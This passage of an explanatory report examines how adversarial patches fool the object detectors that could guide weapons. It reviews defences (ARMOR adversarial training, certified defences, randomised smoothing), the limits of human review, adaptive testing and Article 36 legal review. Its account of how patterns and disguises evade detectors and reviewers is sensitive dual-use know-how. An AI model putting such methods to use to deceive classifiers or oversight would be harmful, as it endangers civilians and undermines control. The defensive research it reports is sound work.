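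Geneva Solutions' *ICRC launches a digital emblem* reported that the emblem was entering an "operational phase", which may suggest more than has happened. Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace*, published for the launch, describes the new phase as a move from developing the concept towards testing and standards, and acknowledges that cyberspace has no widely adopted equivalent of the red cross yet. *Digital Emblems (diem)*, a page kept by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, listed one document adopted by the working group that month: the list of requirements by Fainchtein and colleagues. The ADEM specification was still an individual proposal.

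The working group's current rules require each emblem to identify its asset by a domain name. Unlike a hospital's server, an ambulance usually has no domain name, so the project does not yet help drones identify ambulances on the road. States would also have to add the emblem to the law of war, which D'Cunha and Vignati expect them to do once the technical standards are complete.

Proposals also differ on who should oversee the use of emblems. Hinck and colleagues would have a central, neutral authority certify them and suggest the ICRC. D'Cunha and Vignati insist that no international body should authorise individual uses. Their approach lets a medical service decide quickly whether displaying an emblem is safe, but it leaves the enemy to judge whether to believe whoever endorsed it.

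### Training a detector to resist patterns

Cross-checks leave the classifier as it was. Adversarial training tries to improve it by showing it attacks during training. In symbols, the owner looks for network weights θ that achieve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y is the correct answer, f_θ is the network and L measures its error. The inner step finds the most damaging change δ from a set Δ of changes an opponent might make. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image, and training repeats the two steps many times. The owner has to choose Δ, and training may give little protection against a change outside it.

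In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) summarise the drawbacks of adversarial training found in earlier work. Accuracy on ordinary images dropped by up to 20% in one line of research and by 36% for one object detector. The method also needs a lot of data, but a drone's owner may have only a few hundred labelled pictures of the area where it will fly. When Wang and colleagues tried adversarial training on so few images, it was unstable and performed badly on everything.

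They replaced both resource-intensive parts. Their method, ARMOR, blacks out everything except the cars in the training pictures, so the network cannot rely on the background. It then puts patches of random noise on the cars instead of searching for the worst possible pattern. A network trained only on such pictures learns to treat anything that isn't black as a car, so a last stage of training mixes the original pictures back in.

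Wang and colleagues trained a detector on 780 images of a street seen from above and tested it on 63 others. The table shows the detector's average confidence that a car is present. The usual threshold for a detection is 0.50. "Fine-tuned" means ordinary training on the same street.

| Pattern on the car's roof | Original detector | Fine-tuned | ARMOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
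| Designed without knowledge of the defence | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Designed against the defended detector | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Printed, designed without knowledge of the defence | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |

The other defences in the comparison reached at most 0.48 against an attacker who did not know about them and 0.30 against one who did. One of them tries to find patches and cover them. In a published example, it found only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car with the covered patch.

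ARMOR's gain is large, but the detector probably still missed some cars. Its scores averaged 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.20, so a fair number probably fell below 0.50. The printed test used only the pattern designed without knowledge of the defence. Training on sharp pictures of cars also made ARMOR less confident when the picture was blurred. With fast-moving toy cars and no pattern, its confidence averaged 0.65, against 0.95 for the fine-tuned detector. All these attacks tried to hide a car, so the experiments do not test whether ARMOR would stop a pattern that makes a villager look like a soldier.

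### Defences that come with a proof

A certified defence comes with a proof that no pattern within stated limits can change the result. One approach is to run the detector on several copies of the image, each with a different part covered. If the opponent's patch is small enough, at least one copy hides it completely and leaves enough of the object in view. The owner counts an object as present if the detector finds it in any copy.

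The proof holds whatever the patch looks like, so an opponent gains nothing by studying the defence. But Wang and colleagues note that ObjectSeeker, a defence of this type, fails against several patches or a large one. A sheet on a car's roof covers much of the car as seen from above, and a mask big enough to hide the sheet may hide the car as well. Counting an object if any copy contains it also gives an opponent who wants a false detection more chances to cause one, so the owner again reduces the risk of one error by increasing the risk of the other.

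Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee differently, by adding random noise to many copies of an image and combining the detector's results. It can take thousands of runs per frame, which is impractical for a small drone. The guarantee covers slight changes spread over the whole image, but not a patch, which drastically changes a small part of it. In the 2026 tests by Wang and colleagues, even a patch of random noise that wasn't designed to deceive the detector cut the smoothed detector's average confidence from 0.91 to 0.46.

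### What a human reviewer can catch

Amoroso and colleagues regard human control as a fail-safe because people and neural networks make different mistakes. Slightly altering a photograph of a school bus can cause a classifier to label it an ostrich, a mistake no human operator would make. The argument is strong for patterns optimised to fool a classifier. Someone monitoring the sentry guns would have seen villagers carrying turtle figurines, and someone reviewing the strike on the villager would have seen a man in an unusual shirt.

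Human review is much weaker against ordinary disguise, which people invented to deceive other people. In the reports from Pokrovsk, human drone operators could not tell soldiers from residents. A reviewer also cannot see what an ambulance is carrying.

The reviewer needs the picture as well as the classifier's conclusion, because "combatant, 0.93" alone provides no independent evidence. An explanation from the software may not help, because opponents can attack that too. Amoroso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers slightly altered a photograph of a truck. The classifier still reported a truck, but its explanation pointed only to the clouds in the background. A reviewer who saw that might reject a correct result, and a manipulated explanation could presumably also make a wrong result look convincing.

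Even when reviewers can see the picture, they may defer to a machine that is usually right. Suppose a filter sends a reviewer 1,000 approvals, five of them wrong, and a reviewer who studies every picture catches four of the five. A reviewer who trusts the machine and studies only a quarter of the pictures would then catch one on average. These numbers are invented, and real reviewers may do better or worse, but a reviewer can clearly sign every approval without checking every picture.

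Sending reviewers only the unclear cases, as Hinck and colleagues suggest for emblems that a weapon cannot verify, saves time and works for genuinely ambiguous cases. But it misses successful deceptions, because they look clear to the classifier. The villager with a score of 0.93 passed every check, so a filter that refers only borderline scores would never have sent his case to a reviewer. Reviewing all approvals of force is slower, but it covers the errors that kill people.

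An enemy can exploit the delay that human review causes. Hinck and colleagues point out that if a weapon pauses whenever it detects an emblem, the target gains time to defend itself and perhaps destroy the weapon, even if the reviewer eventually overrides the emblem. An enemy can also jam the link to the reviewer. If the weapon then holds fire, jamming becomes an easy way to cause a wrongful block, and if it goes ahead alone, it acts without review when the enemy is most likely to be interfering.

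### Testing against opponents who adapt

Testing a defence against old attacks measures how well it handles attackers who don't know about it. Wang and colleagues also changed their own attack on ARMOR in five ways. One change weakened the attack, and the other four reduced the detector's confidence from 0.62 to between 0.57 and 0.48. The most effective change, starting the search from a random pattern instead of the one that had worked on the original detector, brought it to 0.48, just below the detection threshold. They appear to have tried the changes one at a time, so a combination might do better. A buyer who saw only the defence's score of 0.73 against an uninformed attacker would overestimate it, because it scored 0.48 against the best-informed attacker they tried.

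A clean result also needs many attempts, as the 21 photographs of the printed decal showed. For a larger number n of independent attempts, the same 95% bound is roughly 3/n. To claim fewer than one wrongful approval per thousand attempts, testers need about 3,000 failed attacks in a row, and the claim covers only attacks like the ones they tried. They should count wrongful approvals and wrongful blocks separately, which DARPA's SABER programme may not do.

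Article 36 of the Protocol already requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Scholz and Galliott add that, according to the official 1987 commentary, this duty extends to existing weapons after a modification that alters their function. Installing an action filter would therefore require a review, even if the filter can only abort attacks.

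Article 36 leaves the method of review to each state. Scholz and Galliott explain that reviewers usually examine a weapon's technical performance and assume that people will decide how to use it. A filter makes part of that decision, so reviewers would also have to examine how the filter makes it. Deception makes the review harder. The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Amoroso and colleagues warn that a weapon that meets this standard in ordinary conditions can abruptly fail it under attack. Reviewers who do not test the weapon under attack could approve it in good faith.

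An army that discovers a new disguise wants to retrain its classifier within days, but each new version may make different mistakes, and a full legal review could take months. It is unclear how much retraining counts as a modification that requires a new review. A state could approve the retraining procedure in advance, together with a set of attacks that every new version must withstand. Testers would have to keep adding to that set, since a classifier trained to pass a fixed test may not withstand other attacks.

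Outsiders would find it difficult to check any of this, because software can change after an inspection and nobody can see from a weapon's exterior whether a person controlled it. Amoroso and colleagues favour a proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts, that weapons should automatically record each engagement and store the record securely. An international body could then ask for the record if it had evidence of unlawful use. If the record includes the original images and the classifier's labels, investigators could work out whether the filter had a bad rule or somebody had deceived its classifier.
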